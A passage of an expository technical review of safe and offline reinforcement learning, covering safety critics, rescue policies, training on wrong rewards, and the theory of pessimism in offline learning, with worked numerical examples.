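The paper compared the learning rules of CSC and SQRL with a third rule from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. The third rule is

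Q_S(s, a) ← (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min( l(s), Q_S(s′, a′) )

Here l(s) is the distance to the edge, which is negative outside the allowed region, and a′ is the action of the best possible safety controller. When γ is close to 1, Q_S is roughly the smallest distance to the edge that the particle will reach under that controller. A positive value means the state is safe. For the particle at 0.5, the smallest distance is 0.18 at the lower speed and −0.22 at the higher speed.

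All three critics learned from data collected by a policy that acted at random. The score was AUROC, the chance that a critic ranks a randomly chosen safe state as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The paper's appendix calls this measure classification accuracy. The results are averages over five seeds.

| Learning rule | Safety signal | Best settings found | Double integrator | Dubins' car |
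|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Distance to the edge | – | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| SQRL | 1 at failure, otherwise 0 | γ = 0.9 | Reasonably good | Clearly worse |
| CSC | 1 at failure, otherwise 0 | γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 | Below SQRL | Below SQRL |

For CSC, the researchers tried penalty weights (α) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and the smallest worked best. At α = 0, CSC's learning rule is the same as SQRL's, and SQRL's critic did better on both problems. This suggests that no penalty was best, although the two critics also used different discount factors and learning rates.

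The penalty probably hurts here because it raises the estimated risk of actions that the evaluated policy chooses more often than the policy that collected the data. In this test the evaluated policy was the best safety controller, which accelerates, brakes or turns as hard as it can, and a random policy rarely does that. So the penalty made the safest actions look risky. An equal increase in every state would not have changed the ranking, but the increase varied from state to state.

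This is a severe test for CSC, whose penalty normally compares an agent's policy with its own recent versions. The reachability rule also had an advantage, since it received a distance at every step while the others learned only from failures. The paper argues that such distances are often available in practice, for example from a car's sensors. The test covers only the learning rule on fixed data, without CSC's filter or policy updates. Still, it is the most direct evidence on whether the penalty makes a critic more accurate, and in this test the penalty did not.

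### A critic that expects reckless behaviour

A safety critic can be too cautious even when it is trained without a conservative penalty. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Learning to be Safe*, the paper that introduced SQRL. The risk of an action depends on what the agent does next. If the critic learns from all the agent's past experience, much of its data comes from an early policy that acted almost at random. Even a careful action then looks dangerous, because reckless actions tend to follow it in the data.

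Suppose a robot takes a careful step along a ledge. Its chance of falling at the next step is 30% if it then acts recklessly and 2% if it stays careful. With SQRL's discount factor of 0.7, and ignoring later risks, the careful step has a value of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the first case and 0.014 in the second. SQRL's usual threshold is 0.1, so a filter using the value based on reckless behaviour would reject the step, even though it would also block the reckless actions that make the step dangerous.

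SQRL's remedy is to estimate the risk of the filtered policy, in which the critic removes every action above the threshold. This is circular, because the critic determines which actions the filtered policy can take, and those actions determine what the critic learns. Early in training, the critic predicted that most actions would fail, so it rejected most of the safe ones too. As a compromise, Srinivasan and colleagues used the filtered policy to collect the critic's training data and trained the critic mostly on recent episodes, but still took the next action in the backup from the unfiltered policy. CSC's backup also uses the unfiltered policy, so it has the same source of excess caution, and its penalty adds more.

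SQRL trains in two phases. During pre-training, the agent practises an easier version of the task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator. It then learns the real task while the critic filters its actions. In pre-training, the agent prefers actions just below the risk threshold, because they give the critic the most information about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, whereas CSC's fallback picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, which gives the critic less information about that boundary.

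Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase stays below the threshold, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be perfect, the pre-training data must cover everything the agent meets later, and a safe action must always exist. They also assume that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the proof therefore doesn't cover actions with a 5% chance of causing a fall, a risk that a designer would worry about. Because the bound is on a discounted probability, even a certain fall is below the threshold if it is seven steps away.

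SQRL was tested in three simulated environments against soft actor-critic, which has no safety critic, and four earlier methods for safe reinforcement learning, including CPO. Every method went through the same two phases.

In the "drunk spider" task, the agent has to reach a goal while random noise disturbs its movements. It can cross a narrow bridge between two pits of lava or take a longer path around them. While learning the second task, SQRL fell into the lava in only 1% of cases. All the methods eventually found a good policy, but only SQRL was safe while learning it. In another task, a four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. SQRL fell about 5% of the time, and soft actor-critic fell about three times as often. SQRL also learned faster on this task, because falls end an episode early and reduce the agent's reward.

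These figures leave out failures during pre-training, which lasted 50,000 steps for the spider and 500,000 for the walking robot. CSC's results count every failure from the first episode, so they aren't comparable with SQRL's 1%. SQRL's figure is relevant when a designer can pre-train the agent in a safe setting that resembles the real task.

In the third task, a simulated hand with 24 joints had to turn a cube without dropping it, and the second phase required a larger turn than the first. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but soft actor-critic became better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe SQRL's policy as overly cautious. A likely reason is that the critic had learned what was dangerous from smaller turns, so the movements needed for a larger one were unfamiliar. In a separate test on the walking robot, training the critic online gave a much higher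 reward in the second phase, which they attribute to the critic being less pessimistic.

When no action passed the safety critic's check, SQRL took the one with the lowest estimated risk, as CSC does. This fallback can also halt the task. The actions it chose typically steadied the robot but limited the reward the robot could collect in the rest of the episode.

A designer can adjust the amount of caution through the threshold, which is a more direct control than CSC's χ. Across several trials, the spider consistently took the long way round the lava with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. But the right threshold and discount factor differ between tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both during pre-training, because testing values on the real task would be unsafe.

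### Handing control to a rescue policy

Recovery RL keeps SQRL's learning rule for the critic, according to *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, but replaces SQRL's fallback with a separate rescue policy. However, this policy is trained only to avoid failure, so it may stop the agent from making progress.

The racing paper's experiments show how this can happen. They used a simulation of the Thruxton circuit in Britain, which is 3.8 kilometres long. The researchers first derived a fixed safety critic and rescue controller from a simple model of a car. The controller braked and steered towards the middle of the track whenever the car came too close to danger. It was very effective at first. A car that drove at random completed 0.5% of a lap without it and more than 80% with it. A learning agent, again soft actor-critic, began at slightly over 5% of a lap without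 it and close to 80% with it.

The rescue controller was too cautious at low speed. It braked hard at any sign of danger, so the learning agent began at less than 10 kilometres per hour. As training went on, the agent learned to drive faster without triggering the controller. At high speed the controller was unsafe, because full braking combined with steering made the car lose its grip and spin. The share of the lap that the agent completed fell over time.

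The researchers' method, SAGE, learns both the critic and the rescue policy during training, using the reachability rule and the view from the car's camera. It recovered more smoothly than the fixed controller and could use a safety margin of 3 metres instead of 4.2. SAGE did better than the other agents but still drove far more slowly than a human racing driver.

They also tested SAGE in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. SAGE broke the safety rules much less often than CPO and another constrained method, but with some loss of performance. Some of the competing methods drove through hazards to reach the goal sooner. SAGE has no equivalent of χ that would allow a small risk in exchange for a large reward, because reachability theory treats safety as absolute.

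### Pessimism about safety, optimism about learning

A rescue policy can also have some skill at the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe but mediocre policy, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data. Its method, SOOPER, lets the agent explore as long as the rescue policy could still take over and keep the episode within its safety budget.

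SOOPER learns a model of the environment from an ensemble of neural networks, and treats the disagreement σ between their predictions as a measure of how little it knows. Before each action, it calculates

cost so far + expected future cost + λ · (expected future σ)

The second and third terms assume that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. If the total is below the budget d, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the safe policy takes over. (The full formula also discounts later costs.)

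Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. After the proposed action, the safe policy is likely to add 3, and the penalty for uncertainty adds 4. The total is 11, so the safe policy takes over. If more data from similar situations later reduces the penalty to 1, the total falls to 8 and the agent can try the action.

SOOPER's check avoids the problem that Srinivasan and colleagues identified because it is based on the assumption that careful behaviour will follow the proposed action. Unlike CSC, SOOPER also measures uncertainty separately from danger, and its penalty shrinks as the model improves.

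Shrinking the penalty requires data from unfamiliar situations, which a cautious agent tends to avoid. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward when it plans, so the same σ that makes an action less likely to pass the safety check makes it more attractive in planning. The agent seeks out unfamiliar situations as long as the safe policy could still rescue it. In simulated practice, an episode ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can do better itself.

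Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within its budget throughout training with high probability, and that its average performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that the truth lies within the range the model predicts. As with CSC, the theory requires a very large penalty, λ. If costs are at most 1, γ is 0.99, the state has four variables, the noise is 0.1 and the calibration constant is 2, λ must be about 5,900. A disagreement of 0.001 at every step would then add about 590 to the estimated total cost, although the real total can't exceed 100, so the safe policy would be in control nearly all the time.

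Wendl and colleagues tested the effect of λ on a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted range. With larger values, the agent kept to its budget more reliably but earned slightly less reward. They describe this as an inherent trade-off between pessimism and exploration.

An intermediate exploration bonus worked best. If the bonus was too small, the agent explored too little to enlarge the set of policies it could confirm as safe, while too large a bonus made it spend too much time exploring and earn less reward. An agent can therefore remain too cautious even with a reasonable safety check, if nothing leads it to collect the data that would relax the check.

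Excess caution at the start did less lasting harm in tests of SOOPER. On a navigation task, SOOPER started from three policies trained with different degrees of conservatism and reached the best performance from all three without exceeding its budget. In other tasks, the safe policy had to step in less often as training went on.

Another experiment compared two kinds of rescue policy. The agent had learned to reach a large goal and now had to reach a goal half as wide. With a hand-written rescue policy that only braked, the agent stayed within its safety limit but learned more slowly than with SOOPER, whose rescue policy could already reach the larger goal. Agents that used either rescue policy but learned the task from scratch did not master it within 200 episodes.

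Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER outside simulation, on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safe policy came from a simulator, and the agent continued to learn on the real car. Over five seeds, it finished training with about twice the reward of its starting policy, and average costs stayed within the limit throughout. A second version, which started from a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, also improved while staying within its limit.

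SOOPER was the only method that stayed within its budget in all five of the main simulated tasks, but it was not tested against CSC or SQRL, so the results don't show how it compares with a safety critic. It also needs a policy that is safe from the first episode, whereas CSC needs only a failure signal. Such a policy may not exist for a new robot or an unfamiliar environment.

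## Offline learning with the wrong rewards

An offline agent can sometimes learn safe behaviour without a failure signal or even a correct reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets with a wrong one and trained agents on the result. Many of these agents still did well on the true task, and a few beat agents trained on the true reward. Pessimism had kept them close to the data, which in some datasets is enough to produce good behaviour.

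### Zero, random and negated rewards

The three wrong rewards were zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Reversing the sign is an especially hard test for Hopper, the one-legged robot, because its true reward includes a point for every step it stays upright. An agent that simply maximized the reversed reward would fall over as soon as it could. After training, every policy was scored on the true reward.

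They tested CQL, IQL and three other algorithms. ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) trains its critic to rate the policy as low as the data allow, relative to the recorded behaviour, and PSPI is a close relative. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts the next action from recent history and a target return. The data were 15 D4RL datasets for walking and running robots and 15 sets of robot-arm recordings. Including the runs for tuning, the researchers trained about 16,000 agents. These are ATAC's D4RL scores, averaged over ten seeds:

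| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

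On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one. The policy that collected the data stayed upright for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, while ATAC trained on the negated reward stayed upright for 998. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, however, ATAC performed well below imitation learning with every wrong reward.

Li and colleagues contrast these results with online learning, which is known to be sensitive to errors in the reward. They argue that an online agent can go anywhere, so its reward must rank good and bad behaviour correctly everywhere, while an offline agent that stays within its data needs a correct ranking only there. They did not run online agents on the same rewards.

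### How zero rewards can teach survival

Suppose a robot has to cross a ledge in three steps. It can step carefully or rush, and rushing makes it fall. In 80 of the dataset's 100 episodes, the robot rushes at the first step and falls, and the recording stops. In the other 20, it takes three careful steps and the episode ends normally. Every reward is zero, and there is no discounting. Suppose also that the learner assigns a value of −1 wherever the data contain no action to learn from.

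The values follow by working backwards:

- After the third careful step the task is over, so the future value is 0.
- At the third step, stepping carefully is worth 0. Nobody rushed there in the data, so rushing is worth −1. The same holds at the second step.
- At the first step, stepping carefully leads to a state worth 0. Rushing leads to a fallen robot, and since the recording stops there, that state is worth −1.

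The agent therefore steps carefully all the way across. An agent that imitated the data would rush 80% of the time at the first step, and a learner without pessimism would value both recorded actions equally, at 0.

A misleading reward can still make the agent fail if the pessimism is too weak. If the reward for rushing in the data is 0.5 and the value for missing data is −1, rushing is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the agent still avoids it. With a value of −0.3 instead, rushing would be worth 0.2 and the agent would fall. If the reward is −1 per step, as with a negated survival reward, crossing totals −3, while falling at once totals only −1 before the value for missing data is added. That value must then be below −2 for the agent to prefer crossing. Longer tasks need an even lower value because a wrong reward adds up over more steps.

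Li and colleagues built a similar case in a small grid world, where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. The data contained 100 identical episodes that reached the key and 400 that touched the lava, where the recording stopped. They used pessimistic value iteration, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + expected next value − Γ(s, a)

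The penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty about the action. In the grid world it was β/√n, where n is the number of records of the action and β sets the penalty's strength. States missing from the data started with a very low value. The agent earned 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and with each of the three wrong ones. An agent trained by imitation went into the lava and earned −1.19. Because nothing in this grid is random, the low starting value was enough without Γ.

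### Endings carry information too

The ledge example depends on how the dataset records a fall. D4RL marks a fall as the end of the episode, and a standard backup gives such an ending a future value of 0. Rushing would then be worth 0, the same as stepping carefully. Before training on the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues therefore deleted the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d falls, so that falling would take the robot outside the data.

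For the robot-arm tasks, from the Meta-World benchmark, they did the reverse and marked an ending whenever the arm succeeded. The learner treats such an ending as a state where the agent can stay forever. A failed attempt stops after 500 steps, with no record of what comes next. A pessimistic agent therefore prefers to succeed, even though the random and negated rewards in these tasks are higher for wandering about. With the negated reward, ATAC inserted a peg in 92% of attempts, compared with 82% for the true reward and 58% for imitation. It did worse at opening a drawer, succeeding in 35% of attempts with zero rewards and 72% with the true reward, compared with 88% for imitation.

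So the agents did have some information about the task. The rewards were wrong, but somebody had decided which endings to delete and which to add, and those decisions separated failure from success. In many real projects, making those decisions would be easier than writing a reward. A laboratory that stops a robot just before it falls unintentionally produces the same kind of data.

### The theorem and its condition

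The main theorem covers algorithms pessimistic enough to do almost as well as any policy the data cover, under every reward that matches the wrong reward on recorded actions and equals a large negative number −λ on all others. The data are consistent with all such rewards. Each unrecorded action incurs a penalty of λ, so when λ is large the learned policy can hardly ever take one.

In effect, the agent solves a constrained decision process like the one behind safety critics, except that an action outside the data has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is zero. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It differs from choosing a familiar action at each step, because a familiar action can lead to a state with no data, as rushing did on the ledge.

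Staying in the data helps only if the data are suitable. Let ε be the largest loss of true reward among policies that stay in the data and do as well as they can on the wrong reward. The theorem then states that, with high probability,

best true return − learned policy's true return ≤ ε + O(ι)

and that the chance of leaving the data is at most ι. (In long tasks without a fixed end, this is a discounted average.) The error ι shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The theorem also assumes that the data cover the best policy, and it ignores how hard it may be to find a policy that stays in the data.

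ε is zero if the best policy collected all the data, since the only way to stay in the data is to do what that policy did. It is also small if only good episodes last long. Suppose that every recorded episode lasting the full 1,000 steps earns within 50 points of the best return. Then ε is at most 50, however poor the shorter episodes are. But if the data include a bad way to survive and the wrong reward favours it, ε is large and the guarantee is worth little.

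The D4RL results mostly fit this account. On hopper-medium, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so length can't distinguish good episodes from bad ones, and outside the expert data, agents trained with wrong rewards did little better than imitation at best. The medium-replay datasets contain many different ways to stay upright. With the zero and negated rewards on hopper-medium-replay, PSPI kept the robot up for all 1,000 steps but scored only 32 and 31. A Hopper that stood still for the whole episode would score about 31 from survival points alone, so these agents had probably learned little more than standing. The same is probably true of ATAC on hopper-random, where it stayed up for 959 steps and scored 30.5.

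Pessimism can't be the only reason that an offline learner does well with a wrong reward. The decision transformer learns no pessimistic values, but its scores on hopper-medium were between 62 and 64 with every reward.

### Why CQL often failed

Li and colleagues proved that nine algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI, are pessimistic enough for the theorem to apply. CQL isn't one of them, and its results were much less consistent.

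| Dataset | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| walker2d-medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| halfcheetah-random | 30.7 | – | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

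On Walker2d, CQL failed with wrong rewards on every dataset except the expert one. But it also failed with the true reward once Li and colleagues had deleted the falls. The deletion is therefore enough to explain the failures, and the wrong rewards may have contributed little. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable when no transition is marked as an ending. ATAC and PSPI scored about the same with and without the falls.

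HalfCheetah gives a cleaner test because it has no falls to delete. On the random data, CQL clearly needed the reward. On the medium data, CQL with the wrong rewards scored about the same as imitation (42.2), and the true reward added 14 points. On the medium-expert data, CQL did slightly better with zero rewards than with the true ones, so its score with the true rewards is poor evidence that it uses the reward at all there.

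All these scores are also somewhat inflated. For each dataset and reward, the researchers tried up to four settings that affect the degree of pessimism and kept the one with the best true score. A designer who lacks the true reward can't choose a setting this way.

### Safe behaviour from filtered data

According to the theorem, an agent trained only on safe states should mostly stay in safe states if some safe policy stays within the data. The policy that collected the data need not be safe. Li and colleagues give hopper-medium as an example on their project page. The robot that collected the data often fell, but each recording stops as the fall begins, so the data are safe.

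They tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which a simulated point or car presses buttons, drives in circles, reaches goals or pushes objects. They removed every transition with a safety cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, giving neither algorithm any cost information. They compared the results with those of the best specialized safe-learning method for each dataset, which used all the data and was given the cost limit.

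ATAC met the limit on 9 of the 16 datasets, PSPI on 6 and the specialized methods on 7. On the four circle tasks, ATAC and PSPI both had costs between 2.4 and 6 times the limit. The specialized methods also did poorly there, but their worst cost was about 2.5 times the limit, and one of them met it. ATAC's safety sometimes came with lower reward. On the easier of the two tasks in which a point pushes an object, ATAC scored 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the best specialized method, and both stayed within the limit.

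Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and each comes from three random seeds. Removing the unsafe transitions also required someone to label them first. Still, the learning algorithm needed no safety critic, no failure limit and no examples of failure. That could matter in medicine, where harming patients to collect such examples would be unethical.

### Good scores without learning the task

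Shin, Dragan and Brown had already noticed that the reward often makes little difference, both in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) and in an earlier version of that work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021). Before testing methods that learn a reward from human preferences, they checked what happens with no useful reward.

Shin and colleagues' main results use advantage-weighted regression, a form of weighted imitation. On halfcheetah-medium, it earned 4,096 points with the true reward and 3,984 when every reward was replaced with the dataset's average. On hopper-medium, the constant reward did slightly better, 1,193 against 1,152. But in a medium-sized maze, the constant reward reduced the return from 134.6 to 30.5, below the 44.8 of a random policy. The maze data show a ball travelling to many different places, and only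 the reward identifies the right one. They concluded that many D4RL datasets can't test reward learning, because an agent can score well on them with a useless reward.

With zero rewards, their algorithm reduces to imitation, which explains much of what they saw. But it doesn't explain why ATAC scored 94 on hopper-medium when imitation scored 53. The account based on pessimism and episode length helps explain that gap.

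Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check. They divide the best possible score by the difference between it and the worst score under the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give a ratio of about 12 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. A high ratio means the data produce good behaviour with little help from the reward, so a high score on such a dataset isn't good evidence that an algorithm can maximize reward.

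This insensitivity to rewards is a problem when the data contain unwanted behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that if the data reflect racial or gender bias, changing the rewards may not remove it, because a pessimistic agent stays close to the behaviour in the data.

### Misleading rewards chosen on purpose

Random and negated rewards are a weak test of robustness because they aren't designed to mislead a particular agent. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) studies an adversary who alters the recorded rewards within a limited budget, without knowing which algorithm will train on them. On D4RL data, the attack succeeded against CQL, IQL and TD3+BC in most cases and did far more damage than random changes.

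This doesn't contradict the theorem. Pessimism keeps the agent within the data, but when the data cover both good and bad policies, the agent's choice between them still depends on the reward. A designer who doesn't trust the source of the rewards therefore can't rely on pessimism for protection. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) works out which decision processes, among those linear in known features, are robust to altered rewards because of their structure.

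*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes use of the pull towards the data when inferring a reward from expert demonstrations. This normally requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, and pessimistic values speed it up by keeping the search near what the expert did. If the expert always goes left, for example, going right gets the lowest possible value, −1/(1 − γ), so the agent has little reason to explore it.

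Li and colleagues also argue that more diverse data can hurt when the reward is poor, because it adds examples of bad ways to survive. In job scheduling, by contrast, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that broad data from random schedules helped a conservative learner, while narrow data left it undervaluing useful actions it had rarely seen. The rewards there were correct and added up exactly to the change in total completion time. Every schedule also took the same number of decisions, so episode length did not indicate quality. The choice between narrow and broad data therefore depends partly on how far the designer can trust the reward.

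## How much pessimism offline learning needs

Pessimism protects an offline agent from actions that look good only because the data contain few examples of them. It also makes the agent pass over rarely tried actions that really are good. A dataset with two actions is enough to show both effects. Action A has 100 records with an average reward of 0.5, and action B has 4 records with an average of 0.7. The agent values each action at

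average reward − α/√n

where n is the number of records. With α = 1, A is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and B is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the agent picks A. Without the penalty it would pick B. If A's true mean is 0.5, the outcome depends on B:

| B's true mean | Earned with the penalty | Earned without it | Effect of pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Four records are weak evidence for either case. Suppose the rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, and B's average reward was equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 before anyone tried it. The four records then make 0.7 only slightly more likely, at 58%. B's expected reward is 0.53, so ignoring the penalty is slightly better. But if nine out of ten rarely tried actions are worth only 0.3, B's expected reward is 0.35 and the pessimistic choice is clearly right. The best amount of pessimism depends on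 how good rarely tried actions usually are, which can't be learned from a dataset with few records of them.

The count penalty shrinks as records accumulate. If B's average stayed at 0.7, the agent would switch to B after 12 records. CQL's standard penalty doesn't shrink this way, because it is based on the ratio π/π_β and not on the number of records. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats that ratio minus 1 as an implicit measure of uncertainty.

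### Why subtracting uncertainty helps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the reward an offline agent loses, compared with the best policy, into three parts:

loss = −E_π̂[errors] + E_π*[errors] + optimization error

π̂ is the learned policy and π* is the best one. An error is the correct backup minus the estimated one, summed over the steps of an episode, so it is negative when the estimate is too high. The last part is never positive if the agent takes the highest-valued action in every state.

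The first part, the selection of overestimated actions, is the most harmful. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation because the agent picks π̂ using the same data that contain the errors. For a single decision, the second part has no such bias, because the best policy doesn't depend on the data.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) that is at least as large as the error in the backup, for every state and action, with high probability. No estimate is then too high, the first part can't be positive, and the loss is at most

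2 · E_π*[sum of Γ over the episode]

For a single decision, suppose each action's average is within its penalty of the action's true value. The chosen action is then worth at least its penalized estimate, which is at least as high as the best action's penalized estimate because the agent chose the highest. The best action's penalized estimate is at most twice its penalty below its true value, so the agent loses at most twice that penalty. In the example with A and B, the loss is at most 0.2 when A is the better action and at most 1.0 when B is.

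The bound contains only the penalties along the best policy's path, so the data need to cover what a good policy would do but can contain almost nothing about bad actions. Earlier theory usually required data on every action that any policy might take, which real datasets rarely provide.

Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for linear decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. There

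Γ = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where φ lists the features of a state and action, and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records plus the identity matrix. If every state and action has a feature of its own, this becomes β/√(n + 1), nearly the penalty in the example. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on d and on the number of steps H.

The guarantee is more useful for showing which data matter than for predicting performance. When K episodes cover the best policy's path well, the bound on the loss is d^(3/2) · H²/√K, times a constant and a logarithmic term. With 10 features (d), 100 steps per episode (H) and a reward of at most 1 per step, the total reward can't exceed 100. Even ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound only falls to 100 after 10 million episodes.

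### One overestimate is enough to mislead

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) explain in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* why overestimates are worse than underestimates. To choose well, an agent needs just one good policy whose value it doesn't underestimate by much, but it must avoid large overestimates for every other policy, because a single bad policy with an inflated value can lead it to choose wrongly.

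Their example has 1,000 actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and has one trial. At least one of these 999 trials will almost certainly have succeeded, giving that action an average reward of 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will choose such an action and get a reward of 0.01 on average, although the data contain overwhelming evidence for a better one. Subtracting a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the action's number of trials, lowers the lucky action's estimated value to 0 and the first action's to about 0.98.

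They also bound the loss for a penalty whose weight α runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism). If u is the uncertainty about a policy's value and U is the largest uncertainty about any policy, the bound is the smallest value, over all policies, of

(shortfall from the best policy) + (1 + α) · u + (1 − α) · U

Suppose u is 0.1 for the best policy and U is 1. For that policy, the expression falls from 1.1 at α = 0 to 0.65 at α = 0.5 and 0.2 at α = 1. Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between the extremes. That may be true of the reward an agent earns, but it doesn't follow from the bound. Since u is never larger than U, raising α can never increase the bound, and full pessimism always minimizes it. A designer therefore can't use this worst-case bound to decide when to be less cautious.

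They distinguish penalties based on uncertainty from penalties for moving away from the behaviour policy, and place CQL in the second group. Methods in this group may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the penalty remains after the uncertainty has gone. In tests in a small grid world, with datasets of up to 200,000 records, agents with an uncertainty penalty approached the best possible performance, while agents penalized for leaving the behaviour policy improved on imitation but levelled off.

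Buckman and colleagues expected better uncertainty estimates for neural networks to make CQL and similar methods obsolete. In 2020 they had no estimate they considered sound, so they used only the second kind of penalty in their own tests with neural networks. Their prediction has only partly come true. EDAC, which relies on disagreement between networks, led on the robot tasks in the CORL comparison but scored zero in AntMaze.

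The neural network tests also included a case where pessimism hurt. On Freeway, one of four simplified Atari games, the pessimistic agent barely beat imitation, while ordinary learning was close to optimal when the recorded policy was moderately random. The data was probably varied enough that there was little overestimation to prevent.

### Problems where pessimism loses

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the idea that theory favours pessimism. They study single decisions with a fixed number of records per action, and a family of rules that choose the action with the highest

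average reward − α/√n

A positive α gives pessimism, zero gives the greedy choice, and a negative α gives optimism, which favours rarely tried actions. All three are minimax optimal as long as the magnitude of α stays within a limit set by the number of actions and records. This means that no rule has a much smaller worst-case loss.

The worst problem is one where the least-tried action might be either the best or a mistake, and there is too little data to tell which. Every rule, pessimistic or optimistic, then risks a loss of about 1/√n for that action. In the example, a pessimistic rule fails if B is worth 0.7, and an optimistic one fails if B is worth 0.3. The guarantee is also loose. With two actions and 10,000 records of each, it only limits the loss to about 0.21, where the largest possible loss is 1.

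Their results for particular problems are more informative. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action has many records. The optimistic rule does well if every action worse than some good action has many records, because the data then rule out the bad choices. The second condition is usually harder to meet. Suppose 5 of 10 actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the others have one each. The bound on the pessimistic rule's loss is then lower than the bound on the optimistic rule's loss in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions instead of ten, the guarantee is only 50%.

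That calculation compares upper bounds, but simulations of actual losses showed the same pattern. With two actions, pessimism and optimism each did better on half the problems, and as the number of actions grew, pessimism did better on nearly all of them. Xiao and colleagues also built problems with 100 actions where optimism did better, because the policy that collected the data had rarely chosen the good actions. In many real datasets, a competent person or program chose the actions, so good actions appear more often than they would by chance, which favours pessimism further.

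They also prove that no rule is best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem where its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another reasonable rule. This can matter little in practice, because the theorem concerns the ratio of two losses, and both can be tiny. In the pair of problems used in the proof, with 100 records of each action, the greedy rule picks the wrong action less than once in a trillion tries. A rule biased in the right direction is wrong even less often, which makes the ratio enormous even though the difference is negligible.

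Xiao and colleagues did find a standard by which pessimism is better. They compare the loss on each problem with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, assuming its identity is known. Pessimism is nearly optimal by this measure, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. To do well by this measure, a rule must perform well when the data are informative about the best action, but it may perform poorly when they aren't. This fits the result of Jin and colleagues, whose bound also depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. A designer who expects the best action to be missing from the data has no reason to prefer this standard.

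### Milder penalties

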